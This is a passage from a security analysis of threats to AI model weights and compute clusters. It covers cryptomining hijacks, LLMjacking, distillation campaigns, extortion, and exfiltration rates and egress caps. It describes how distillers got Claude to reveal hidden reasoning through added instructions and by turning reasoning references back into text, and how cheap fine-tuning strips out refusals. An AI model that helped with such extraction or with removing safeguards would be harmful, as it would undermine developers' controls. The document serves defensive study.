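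The storage file system at SAP trusted any machine that could reach it, which is the failure NIST warns HPC centers about. The academic literature on cluster design would have been a good guide to this failure, although the published intrusions at HPC centers include no comparable case.

A flaw in widely used software can defeat isolation at many providers at once. In July 2025 Wiz disclosed such a flaw in the Nvidia toolkit that gives containers access to GPUs. A malicious container could use it to gain root access to the server, and the attack took only three lines in the file that defines the container. On a server shared between customers, root access could expose every customer's models and data.

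Renting the whole server removes that danger, but a previous customer's changes to the server can remain. In 2019 the security firm Eclypsium rented a physical server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to the software of its built-in management controller and returned the machine. When the researchers rented the same server again, the change was still there. A hostile customer could have left a backdoor in that software, beneath any operating system the next customer installed. IBM responded that it would reinstall the software between customers.

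All four were demonstrations, and none is known to have exposed a frontier model. Wiz and Eclypsium chose what to test and published what worked, so their results don't show how often isolation fails. A developer with a data center to itself avoids most of these routes, but one that rents servers by the month has to rely on the provider to check each machine before handing it over.

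## What intruders want: computing time, data or weights

An intruder who wants computing time only needs to reach a machine that will run their program, while one who wants model weights has to reach the checkpoint store or a job that reads it. Intruders sought computing time in two of NCSA's eleven recent attacks, both of which ended in cryptocurrency mining, and on some of the European machines in 2020. Whether the same people will attack AI clusters depends partly on how much they could earn from stolen computing time or weights.

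### What a cluster earns by mining

A cryptocurrency such as Monero pays people to maintain its ledger. Their computers compete to solve a puzzle by making enormous numbers of guesses, called hashes, and the winner receives newly issued coins. Over time, a miner's share of the coins matches their share of the guesses:

daily income = (cluster hash rate ÷ network hash rate) × coins issued per day × price per coin

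Monero suits HPC centers because its mining puzzle runs best on ordinary processors. The network issues 0.6 coins about every two minutes, or 432 a day. In mid-2025, miners worldwide made roughly 5 billion guesses a second, and a coin sold for about $300. Both figures change from week to week.

Balena, the University of Bath's machine, had 3,000 processor cores. If each core made 500 guesses a second, a plausible rate for processors of its age, the whole machine would make 1.5 million, or 0.03% of the network's total:

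0.0003 × 432 × $300 ≈ $39 a day

In 2020 the network was smaller and issued more coins, so Balena might have earned twice as much. Either way, the electricity would probably have cost more than the coins were worth, so mining on a machine like this makes sense only for someone who doesn't pay for the power.

The larger of Meta's two research clusters had about 16,000 GPUs, in some 2,000 servers with eight each. If the ordinary processors in each server made 50,000 guesses a second, the cluster would make about 2% of the network's guesses and earn around $2,500 a day. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU per hour, the same cluster would cost $768,000 a day. A miner would therefore earn about a third of one percent of what the stolen computing time would cost to rent.

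The GPUs could mine other coins, but Ethereum, long the most profitable one for GPUs, stopped rewarding miners in September 2022. Monero miners worldwide share 432 coins a day, worth about $130,000 at the price above, so no cluster can earn more than that from Monero, however large it is.

Mining is also easy to notice on a training cluster. A miner that slows one server can slow a whole training job, and engineers look for slow servers because they waste so much money. An intruder who only wants to mine would do better on a test cluster that nobody is watching.

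### Hijacked AI servers

Cryptocurrency miners have been breaking into machine-learning clusters for years. In June 2020 Microsoft reported that attackers had taken over tens of clusters running Kubeflow, a set of tools for machine learning on Kubernetes. The owners had left Kubeflow's control panel open to the internet, and the attackers used it to start containers that mined Monero. A year later Microsoft reported another campaign against Kubeflow, in which the attackers ran one miner on the CPUs and another on the GPUs.

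A bigger series of hijackings involved Ray, an open-source framework that spreads AI work over many machines. Ray accepted jobs without a password because its developer, Anyscale, expected customers to run it inside a closed network, but many didn't. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been submitting jobs to exposed Ray clusters since at least September 2023. In November 2025 Oligo described a second campaign, in which the attackers used hijacked clusters to find and infect others. They removed rival mining software and kept their own processor use to about 60% so that the owners wouldn't notice.

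These attackers got in without needing a stolen account, through services that someone had exposed by mistake, as happened with a database without a password at NCSA in 2021. Past intrusions into academic supercomputers are a good guide to this threat because it depends on careless configuration and the resale value of computing, neither of which is unique to universities. Nobody has reported that either Ray campaign reached a frontier AI cluster.

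Oligo found that the Ray attackers could also access database passwords, cloud credentials, access tokens for OpenAI and Hugging Face and, in some cases, the victims' models. An intruder who comes to mine cryptocurrency may find something more valuable and take that too, or sell the access to someone who wants it. A company that finds a miner on one of its AI servers shouldn't assume that it lost only computing time.

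### Reselling access to models

Criminals now have a more profitable use for stolen AI resources than mining. In "LLMJacking", they break into a company's cloud account and run language models at its expense. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) summarizes findings by Google's threat intelligence team and Google's incident response firm, Mandiant, which dealt with several such cases in 2026. The thieves usually got in with a stolen cloud credential. In several cases they turned on AI services that were switched off in the victim's account.

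One thief supplied stolen keys to Jet Night, an underground service that sells unlimited access to AI models for about $60 a month. In less than eight hours, the thief made more than 500,000 calls to AI models, and the victim faced a bill of nearly $1 million. Jet Night would need more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to earn that much, so the bill is a poor measure of the thieves' profit. But the resellers pay almost nothing for what they sell, and Google expects criminals to eventually prefer this business to cryptocurrency mining.

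Prices support the same conclusion. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the average underground price of AI accounts more than doubled during 2026. It also describes an intruder who used an exposed GitHub token to enter a victim's cloud, set up new servers there and request a larger GPU quota.

Intruders can also use stolen access to attack others. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a company's AI key from one of its software vendors and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain.

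This trade gives intruders a reason to break into an AI developer's systems other than copying weights. An employee's account or an internal key may give access to models that no customer can buy, as it did for the contractors who reached Mythos Preview. People have often stolen computing time from HPC centers, but until recently the centers had no service that a thief could resell by the month.

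### Why training cost is a poor guide to value

Training a large model costs far more than a miner could earn on the same cluster. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 estimated that Meta spent about $170 million to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. At $2,500 a day, a miner on Meta's cluster would need more than 180 years to earn that. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs was more than doubling each year and would pass $1 billion by 2027.

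A stolen model is worth only the advantage it gives over whatever the thief could get legally, minus the cost of using it. The developer's training cost doesn't measure this value. Meta published the Llama 3.1 weights for anyone to download, so stealing them would have been worth nothing, whatever they cost to train.

Using a stolen model requires hardware. The largest K2 model fits on one server with eight GPUs, which would cost about $140,000 a year to rent at $2 per GPU per hour. The most capable models may need several such servers, but the companies that have them don't publish model sizes. Most criminal groups could afford one or two servers. A business with thousands of paying customers would need far more and would be hard to run in secret.

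Stolen computing time could remove some of that cost. Google suspects a Chinese state-linked group it calls UNC6508 of installing open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, inside its victims' cloud accounts. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* explains that this gave the intruders computing power they didn't own and kept their requests away from the monitoring on commercial AI services. A group that can run a downloaded model this way could also run a stolen one if the victim had enough GPUs.

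A stolen model also loses value as other models catch up. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best models. Suppose a thief could earn $1 million a month from a stolen model until a free one matched it. The model would be worth about $4 million to the thief if stolen on the day of its release, and about $2 million if stolen two months later. The developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it, but the thief's income depends only on how long the model stays ahead of free ones.

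An average lead of four months can include longer leads in particular skills. A thief who copied an unreleased model would also have the months before its launch, in addition to that lead. Models that a company withholds because they are dangerous are the most likely to keep their value, since the people who want them can't get anything similar elsewhere.

The value of stolen weights also depends on who takes them. An underground reseller has to earn money before the model loses its lead. A rival developer could study how the model works, train its own models on unlimited output from it and perhaps save months of research, but it would risk prosecution and the loss of foreign customers if anyone recognized the copy. A state intelligence agency doesn't need the model to make a profit and may be willing to spend far more on the theft than any criminal could recover, so estimates of the income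 from a stolen model can't set an upper limit on that threat.

### What a customer can't buy

Anyone can pay to use most frontier models, but one reason to steal the weights is to escape the developer's control over how the model is used. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters questions and answers, keeps records and closes the accounts of customers who break the rules. A thief who runs the model from stolen weights avoids the filters, the records and the account system.

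The trained refusals come with the weights, but they are easy to remove. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish briefly fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 chat model on one GPU for less than $200. The model had refused most harmful requests on two standard tests, and afterwards it refused about 1%. The refusals might be harder to remove from a current model, but a thief could try as many times as they liked without the developer seeing.

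Some thieves may value privacy as much as a model that no longer refuses requests. An intelligence agency that asks a commercial model to help it break into a ministry reveals its target to a foreign company. UNC6508 seems to have accepted a weaker, freely available model partly to avoid this, which suggests that such a group would value a stronger model it could run privately. Thieves can also keep using a stolen copy because the developer can't disable it. Developers can cancel a stolen key, as Jet Night's customers found when the service went down.

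A stolen copy of a model doesn't improve when the developer releases a new version, and it may perform worse without the search tools and other software that surround it in the commercial product. For someone who wants help with ordinary office work, a subscription is better. The people with most to gain from stolen weights are those whose purposes the developer would block, or who need to use the model unobserved.

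### Distillation as a partial substitute

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into anything. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. The policy researcher Toner (2026) told the US Senate that people largely regard this as legitimate unless the developer is building a commercial competitor to the company whose model it uses. AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

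AI developers object when competitors secretly distill their models, which means training other models on their outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

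Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, over nine times the February total for all three companies. At its peak, that campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of almost 5,000 accounts, Alibaba switched to another.

Much of the effort went into obtaining the reasoning Claude produces before it answers. Anthropic normally hides this reasoning because a student model learns more from it than from the answer alone. Alibaba added an instruction to every request that made Claude include its reasoning in the visible reply. Instead of the full reasoning, Claude normally returns a coded reference that Anthropic's servers can look up later in the conversation. Moonshot saved these references, opened new conversations and got Claude to turn them back into text. Another developer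 tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and built a larger campaign around the few that worked.

In September 2026 the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint warning about these campaigns. The agencies named the three companies from Anthropic's February account, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The six companies had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the value of the distilled data.

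Anthropic's list price for output from Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models Alibaba targeted, was $25 per million tokens, so a billion tokens would cost $25,000. A company that can learn from a rival's model that cheaply has less reason to attempt a difficult and plainly criminal break-in.

How much a model learns through distillation is less certain. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in an April memo that the copies can't reproduce the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) adds that he thinks the copies' abilities may not hold up over time. But Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation could substantially improve a model's coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges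 than these campaigns collected. The improvement spread to subjects the exchanges barely mentioned, including dangerous ones, while Claude's safeguards didn't carry over to the copy.

Anthropic and the US government have an interest in making the problem look serious, and outsiders can't check how they traced the accounts. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much a rival's model improved. Still, OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns against their models. According to Mitchell, some of the campaigns against Google involved more than 100 million prompts.

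Distillation can't replace theft when the model isn't publicly available. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. Anyone who wants an ability found only in a restricted model would need to get an approved customer's access or steal the weights. If developers become better at blocking distillation, or hold back more of their best models, weight theft will look more attractive.

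Defending against distillation has little in common with defending a cluster. A distiller uses the same access as paying customers, so segmentation and hardware keys for staff make no difference. The agencies advise AI companies to verify who their customers are and to look for accounts that run day and night or reach their usage limits as soon as they open. They also suggest sending suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them. That could harm honest customers, since a large business running automated work may look much like a distiller. Academic intrusions offer no guidance here because HPC centers haven't had to distinguish customers from competitors.

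### Models held for ransom

Extortion is a simpler way to make money from a stolen model. The thief threatens to publish the model unless the owner pays, and doesn't need GPUs, customers or the knowledge to run it.

Criminals already use ordinary stolen data for extortion. After one break-in at a technology provider, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press the victim to pay. AI companies hold data that would work just as well for extortion, such as users' private conversations. HPC centers have sensitive files too, and someone has offered to sell data supposedly taken from the Tianjin supercomputing center.

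Intruders now also target models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's findings for the second quarter of 2026, published on September 8, include several cases in which extortionists stole proprietary models, source code, prompts or research and threatened to release them. The victims were technology, healthcare, pharmaceutical and media companies in North America and Europe, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*.

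Mandiant investigated the theft of drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare company. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the thieves threatened to publish both. Attackers also took source code, prompts, secrets and the scripts for its models from a company that uses AI to generate media. This case is weaker evidence of model theft than the healthcare case because scripts aren't weights.

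None of the published accounts names a frontier developer as a victim or gives the size of a ransom. A specialized medical model may have been kept in ordinary company storage, with far less protection than a frontier developer gives its weights. The cases show that criminals recognize that owners will pay to keep a model private, but not that the same criminals could steal a frontier model.

The ransom an owner should be willing to pay depends on how much harm publication would do and how much payment would reduce the chance of it. Suppose publication would cost a company $100 million, and the probability that the thieves publish is 80% if the company refuses to pay and 30% if it pays. Paying lowers the expected loss by $50 million, so the company shouldn't pay more than that. The second probability stays well above zero because the company can never confirm that the thieves deleted their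 copies. Even so, $50 million is far more than a miner or a reseller could hope to earn from the same intrusion.

Extortion gives gangs with no interest in AI a reason to steal a frontier model, because they can demand a ransom from its owner. Without extortion, the likely thieves would be the few rivals and states able to run the model profitably. A gang also has an incentive to act before the model loses its value to the owner. If it carries out a threat to publish the weights, they become available to everyone, including people who could never have stolen them.

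State groups are interested too, but there is less evidence of what they have taken. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reported no direct attacks on frontier models by state-backed hackers, and attributed the attempts to copy Google's models to companies and researchers. The September findings describe UNC6508 as seeking proprietary AI research at academic, medical and military research institutions in North America. Earlier investigations found that the group had stayed inside some research networks for more than a year, according to eSecurity Planet.

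UNC6508's targets include the kind of institution that HPC centers serve. Universities and hospitals that now develop their own models are beginning to attract intruders who want those models.

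## Copying the data out

An intruder who wants a file has to copy it to a machine they control. This step, called exfiltration, is easy to disguise at an HPC center because part of the center's purpose is to send large files to distant places. For example, a cosmologist who has simulated the universe on a shared supercomputer wants terabytes of results sent to her own university, and her collaborators abroad want copies too.

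### Networks built for bulk transfer

Ordinary campus networks handle such transfers badly. Most of the traffic uses TCP, the internet's standard method of delivering data reliably, which splits a file into packets. Zurawski (2026), in slides for the Energy Sciences Network (ESnet), which connects US research laboratories, explains that TCP takes a lost packet as a sign of congestion and slows down. In older versions of TCP, the top speed of one connection is roughly:

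speed = packet size ÷ (round-trip time × √share of packets lost)

Suppose a busy firewall drops one packet in 10,000, and each packet holds 9,000 bytes. A connection between two buildings with a round-trip time of one millisecond could still reach about 7 gigabits a second. Across the United States, where the round trip takes about 80 milliseconds, the same loss would limit a connection to 90 megabits a second.

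In 2010, ESnet introduced the Science DMZ, a part of the network reserved for large transfers. It lets data transfer nodes bypass the firewalls that would slow them down, according to *Benchmarking NetBASILISK* (2021). *HACC Cosmological Simulations* (2019) describes Argonne's Petrel storage system, which had eight such nodes with 40-gigabit connections and a shared 100-gigabit link out of the building. Petrel used simple network rules instead of the usual firewalls, admitting only the traffic needed by Globus, a widely used file transfer service.

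Network engineers disagree about how much security is lost when traffic bypasses a firewall. *Protecting sensitive research data and meeting researchers needs* (2017), an account of Duke University's network, acknowledges that such traffic loses the firewall's protection. ESnet's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) says that firewalls in a Science DMZ typically provide no protection beyond what a router's own rules can. ESnet is probably right about attacks by outsiders, since a transfer node runs few programs and simple rules can block any traffic those programs don't need.

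Those rules are much less effective against someone with a researcher's password. *The Petascale DTN Project* (2021) defines a transfer node's job as moving files for a properly authenticated user, and an intruder with a stolen account looks like one. The intruder would copy the files out through the permitted service, at a normal speed, to an outside address like any other.

Engineers are still trying to make these transfers faster. *Performance Evaluation of RED-ONION* (2026) presents a system that can send a single file at full line speed over a dedicated network that bypasses the campus security devices. The system isn't ready for everyday use, but a fast path for one very large file would also help an attacker who had found a model's weights.

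### The Tianjin claim

In February 2026, an anonymous seller claimed to have taken more than 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes) of data from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, China. The center serves more than 6,000 clients, including defense agencies. Nobody has publicly verified the theft.

The offer appeared on a criminal forum on February 4, according to SpyCloud's *February Cybercrime Update* (2026). Two days later, an account called FlamingChina posted samples on Telegram. Yee reports in the CNN story *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers* that the seller advertised research in aerospace, weapons, bioinformatics and nuclear fusion.

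Marc Hofer, a cybersecurity researcher who writes the blog NetAskari, contacted someone who claimed to be the hacker. This person claimed to have got in through a compromised server that controlled logins to the center's virtual private network. They said they then used a botnet, a large group of hijacked computers, to copy the data out piece by piece over six months and store it. In March, NetAskari's *NSCC hack* reported that the person also claimed to still have access to the center and to be negotiating with several buyers.

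The samples are the best evidence of a break-in and make one plausible, but they don't show that anyone copied out 10 petabytes. They include screenshots of internal directories, user credentials, a manual for the center's cluster and a 2025 report, marked secret for ten years, on simulated attacks with a bunker-busting weapon. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told CNN that they were exactly what he would expect from the center. Hofer also thought they were genuine, as he wrote in *China's massive data leak of military secrets*, published in NetAskari. But the samples he saw amounted to a few gigabytes, less than a millionth of the claimed total, and an intruder could have collected that much from a handful of accounts.

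Reported prices differ. SpyCloud reported that the whole dataset was on sale for 10 Monero, which it valued at about $320. According to *駭客宣稱攻陷中國國家超級計算中心 出售「10PB」海量機密* (2026), in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報), 10 Monero bought only the list of files, and the data would go to the highest bidder. The newspaper valued the coins at about NT$120,000, or nearly US$4,000, close to the $3,000 that Hofer reported for the list. SpyCloud's $320 was probably the price of one coin, given by mistake. CNN's sources put full access at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

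Others doubted the whole story. PC Gamer's *Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer* (2026) quotes the malware archivist Vx-underground, who had never heard of FlamingChina and estimated that storing 10 petabytes would cost at least $43,000 a month. A thief could avoid that cost by using other people's computers, but at 100 gigabytes each, one copy would require 100,000 machines. Hofer saw screenshots of a storage system of about the right size, though screenshots are easy to fake.

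The claimed speed is less of an obstacle. Copying ten petabytes in six months would have required an average rate of about 5 gigabits a second, or 55 terabytes a day, which is 5% of the capacity of a 100-gigabit link like Argonne's. Hofer at first thought that someone would have noticed a steady transfer of this size unless the thief had inside help. Cary thought the thief could have avoided attention by sending small amounts to many servers. With 10,000 servers, each would have received about half a megabit a second.

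Sending the data to several destinations hides the theft from an analyst who looks at one destination at a time, but it doesn't reduce the total leaving the center. The Tianjin center could have noticed the theft by comparing each day's outgoing traffic with what its users had asked to send. Whether it kept such records is unknown.

Neither the center nor the Chinese government appears to have confirmed or denied the theft since. Fliegerfaust's *Tianjin supercomputer breach* reports that the center's notices page carried no warning on April 10, but the newest notice there dated from June 2023, so the lack of a warning means little. In September, Chinese security authorities described a case in which foreign hackers stole and resold a research institution's data (李, 2026, *首度承認大量重要數據被駭! 公網伺服器「裸奔」運行 中國國安部公布3案例*). The authorities didn't name the institution, and the hackers had entered through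 a neglected office system, which doesn't match the seller's account of the Tianjin theft.

### How long a model takes to leave

A model's weights are tiny compared with 10 petabytes. The time needed to copy them is:

seconds = 8 × parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ bits per second

The parameters are the model's weights, and the 8 converts bytes to bits. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters takes up one terabyte. At the rate claimed for Tianjin, copying it out would take about 26 minutes.

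OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their best models, so the calculation uses open models instead. The largest K2 model has 379 billion parameters. A trillion is also realistic, since Moonshot released a model of about that size in 2025. The table includes a version of the 379-billion-parameter model compressed to half a byte per parameter.

| Outgoing rate | K2, compressed (190 GB) | K2, full (758 GB) | Trillion parameters (1 TB) |
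|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 15 seconds | 1 minute | 80 seconds |
| 5 gigabits a second (Tianjin claim) | 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 4 hours | 17 hours | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 18 days | 70 days | 93 days |

These are minimum times on an otherwise idle connection. The formula gives 2.2 hours for a terabyte at 1 gigabit per second, but Tierney (2013) allowed three in planning figures for scientists, to leave room for other users.

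A thief with a fast connection could finish copying a model before an analyst had read the first alert. In 2021, NCSA's team took about three and a half hours to disconnect its compromised database server. In that time, a thief could have copied the trillion-parameter model eight times at 5 gigabits per second. At 1 megabit per second, a single copy would have taken three months.

An intruder who controls GPUs on the cluster could compress the weights there before sending them, which would shorten the transfer but somewhat reduce the model's quality. A developer estimating how long it would take to copy the weights out should therefore use the size of the smallest version still worth stealing.

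### Slowing the exit

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a network, or how fast. It works even when the developer doesn't know how the intruder got in, because anyone stealing the data over the network has to send roughly the same amount.

The right cap depends on how long an intruder might go unnoticed. A cap of about 3 megabits a second would make copying out a terabyte take at least 30 days. But some intruders, such as the group UNC6508, stay for more than a year, which is long enough to take a terabyte at only 250 kilobits a second. A cap therefore also needs monitoring that detects when someone is steadily using most of the allowance.

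The cap has to apply to the combined traffic through all the cluster's exits. If a cluster has ten exits and each allows 1 megabit a second, an intruder who uses them all can take a terabyte in about nine days. One forgotten connection with no cap, such as a backup link or a supplier's maintenance line, makes the other caps useless. The device that enforces the cap also has to be outside the control of ordinary administrators, or an intruder with one administrator's account could raise the cap.

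The cluster must also have little legitimate bulk traffic. If engineers need to send out 100 gigabytes of logs a day, the cap has to be at least 9 megabits a second, and a thief who took over that allowance could remove a terabyte in ten days. Downloads also use some of the allowance, because TCP sends short confirmations of the packets it receives. With one 40-byte confirmation for every two 1,500-byte packets, a 1-megabit-a-second cap on outgoing traffic would limit downloads to about 75 megabits a second, so a developer would need a separate way to bring in its training data.

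A network cap does nothing about someone who walks out with a drive, so it also depends on physical security.

Limiting egress does not protect small files. Haslam (November 2026) reported in *Japan's most powerful supercomputer may have been hacked* that an intruder may have stolen the personal data of more than 4,000 users of Fugaku, a supercomputer at the research institute Riken. If each user's name, email address and other details came to 200 bytes, the whole list would take less than seven seconds to send at 1 megabit a second. Passwords, SSH keys and the code for a new training method are also small enough to send out under almost any cap, so an AI company that limits egress still has to protect them in other ways.

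### What developers have deployed

Anthropic has given the clearest public account of an egress limit. In May 2025, when it introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4, the company said it had put preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth from the environments that hold its model weights. Its security systems can block outgoing traffic that looks unusual. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even an intruder who had compromised much of its network would struggle to copy the weights out before someone noticed. It added that the work had forced it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which is useful even while the limits are loose.

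The company didn't publish the rate, the number of exits or the results of any test. Without the rate, outsiders can't use the formula to tell whether the controls would delay a thief by hours or months.

In 2024, OpenAI described a different control, which let its research environment connect only to approved internet destinations. This would stop an intruder from sending weights straight to a botnet, the route the Tianjin seller claims to have used, but it doesn't slow traffic to an approved destination. If the approved destinations include a cloud storage service, the developer also has to limit connections to its own accounts there, because a thief can open an account with the same service.

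### Why a company can do this more easily

An open HPC center couldn't function under a cap of 1 megabit per second, because a researcher would need two and a half years to download 10 terabytes of simulation results. The center could set limits for each account or ask users to announce large transfers, but its thousands of users send different amounts to different places every week. Any limit high enough for the busiest users would let a terabyte through in minutes or hours.

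At an AI company, unlike at an academic supercomputing center, most of the data flows into the cluster, as training data. Researchers can study the results without taking them out, because they need only charts, error messages and samples of the model's output, which are all small. The company can also tell its staff to work inside the cluster, which an academic center can't demand of visiting scientists who have their own laboratories.

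Backups like the K2 Team's copies in Amazon's cloud are the obvious exception, since one set of its largest model's weights would take more than two months to upload under a 1-megabit cap. A developer that wants both backups and a tight cap can keep the second copy inside the protected network, or build a separate link that leads only to its own storage. That storage would then need its own cap on outgoing data, since a thief could otherwise take the weights from it.

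### Training across several sites

Egress limits are harder to maintain when one training run spans several data centers, as Google's did for its first Gemini Ultra model in 2023. The sites have to keep exchanging updates to the model. If two sites train a trillion-parameter model and each sends the other a two-byte update for every parameter once a minute, each site sends 2 terabytes a minute, or about 267 gigabits a second.

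Some training methods need much less bandwidth. In 2023, Google DeepMind reported that its DiLoCo method matched ordinary training in its experiments while communicating 500 times less. In this example, DiLoCo would still need more than 500 megabits a second, hundreds of times what a tight cap allows.

The developer can treat the link as internal and apply the cap only where the combined network connects to the outside world. This works if the link is private and encrypted and every site is equally well protected. Otherwise, an intruder at the weakest site could pull a full copy of the weights across the fast link and look for a way to send it out from there.

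### Serving customers

Deployment creates a similar problem, because the company has to send the finished weights to every data center that will run the model. These transfers are rare and planned, so the company can open a fast path for each one, require approval from two people and close it afterwards. But every new site adds outbound connections, and the company has to limit how much data can leave through them.

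Once the model is running, its replies to customers also have to leave the cluster. If the average reply in the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba was 1,000 tokens long, at about four bytes per token, the replies to that one company came to about 600 gigabytes, more than half the size of the largest K2 model. A cap on an entire inference service's outbound data that was low enough to stop a theft would also cut off customers.

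Capping each server's outbound traffic is more promising, since text takes up so little space. A server that generates 10,000 tokens of plain text a second sends out about 320 kilobits a second. With a cap near that rate, an intruder who replaced every reply with stolen data would need more than nine months to remove a terabyte, and customers would complain on the first day. But an intruder who controlled 1,000 such servers could finish in about seven hours. Images, audio and video would require much higher caps, so a company might want to generate them on separate servers that never hold the weights of its best language model.

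## State operations and insiders

In August 1986, Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who managed computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, looked into a 75-cent discrepancy in the bills for computing time. He found an intruder who was using an absent researcher's account and had gained administrator rights through a badly installed text editor. Stoll let the intruder continue and watched for ten months as he tried to break into about 450 computers, many of them military, and got into more than 30.

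Stoll planted fake files about missile defense to keep the intruder connected long enough for a telephone trace. The trace led to Markus Hess in Hanover. Two of Hess's associates later confessed, and West German investigators learned that the group had been selling what it found to the KGB. A court convicted Hess of espionage in 1990.

Later intrusions at American laboratories rarely ended so clearly. In 2004 someone stole source code from the network company Cisco and broke into NASA's supercomputing division. US prosecutors eventually charged a Swede who had been about 16 at the time. In April 2011 Oak Ridge National Laboratory, home to one of the world's fastest supercomputers, cut its internet connection after a phishing email reached about 530 employees. Of those, 57 clicked on it, and a previously unknown flaw in their browser let the attackers into two machines. The laboratory never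 publicly named a culprit. Reuters reported in January 2023 that a Russian group called Cold River had set up fake login pages for scientists at three US nuclear laboratories, but couldn't tell whether the attempts had succeeded.

Attribution in the Berkeley case depended on a patient astronomer and two confessions. Without them, investigators might have taken Hess for a hobbyist. The teenager reached so many institutions that the intrusions could easily have been mistaken for a state operation. States clearly take an interest in laboratories with supercomputers, but the known methods in these cases are stolen accounts, phishing and software flaws, which criminals also use.

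### RAND's scale of attackers

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the US research organization RAND, is the most detailed public attempt to describe what states could do to an AI company. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It then sorted attacks by operational capacity (OC), meaning the people, time, money and access behind a single operation. The report also defines five security levels (SL), numbered to match the OC levels, so a system at SL3 could probably stop OC3 attackers.

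| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget | Examples of defenses added at the matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and anyone attacking at random | One person, several days | $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks | $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, hardware keys |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months | $1 million | Restricted software for handling weights, an insider-threat program |
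| 4 | Standard operations by leading states | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | Limits on output speed built into hardware |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | Weight storage on a fully isolated network |

Few insiders have a million dollars, but they are in the third row because they start with access that outsiders have to gain. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 fourth-level operations a year. Specialists at the fifth level also have techniques years ahead of anything public.

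Most of the recorded intrusions belong in the first three rows, OC1 to OC3. The attacker who entered NCSA's database server in November 2021 seems to have been attacking at random, and RAND classes random attacks as OC1 regardless of the attacker's skill. The April 2018 intruders were more patient, so OC2 or OC3 is a better guess for them. The record therefore offers little evidence about OC4 and OC5, and RAND's experts also agreed much less about what those attackers could do than about attackers up to OC3.

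### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to a model's weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorized code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system, for example through a forgotten copy
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical access
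- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery

For each vector and each kind of attacker, RAND scores the chance that one operation succeeds from 1 to 5. Each score covers a range of 20 percentage points, from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%). The table compares some of these scores with what HPC centers have published.

| Route | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Published precedent at HPC centers |
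|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaw the victim hasn't patched | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Exposed credentials | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Privilege escalation and similar steps | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| A single zero-day | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | A few |
| A large supply of zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | None known |
| Compromised equipment or services | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | None known |
| Bribed or cooperating staff | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | None known |
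| A planted job candidate | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | None known |
| Direct physical access | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | None known |
| Side channels | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | None known |

Each score is the chance of completing one useful step, not of stealing a model. If a theft took four independent steps, each with a 60 to 80% chance of success, the whole theft would succeed 13 to 41% of the time. If all four steps scored 5, the chance would be above 41%. RAND also assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only basic security. A well-defended AI developer should be harder to steal from than the table indicates, although an attacker can try more than once.

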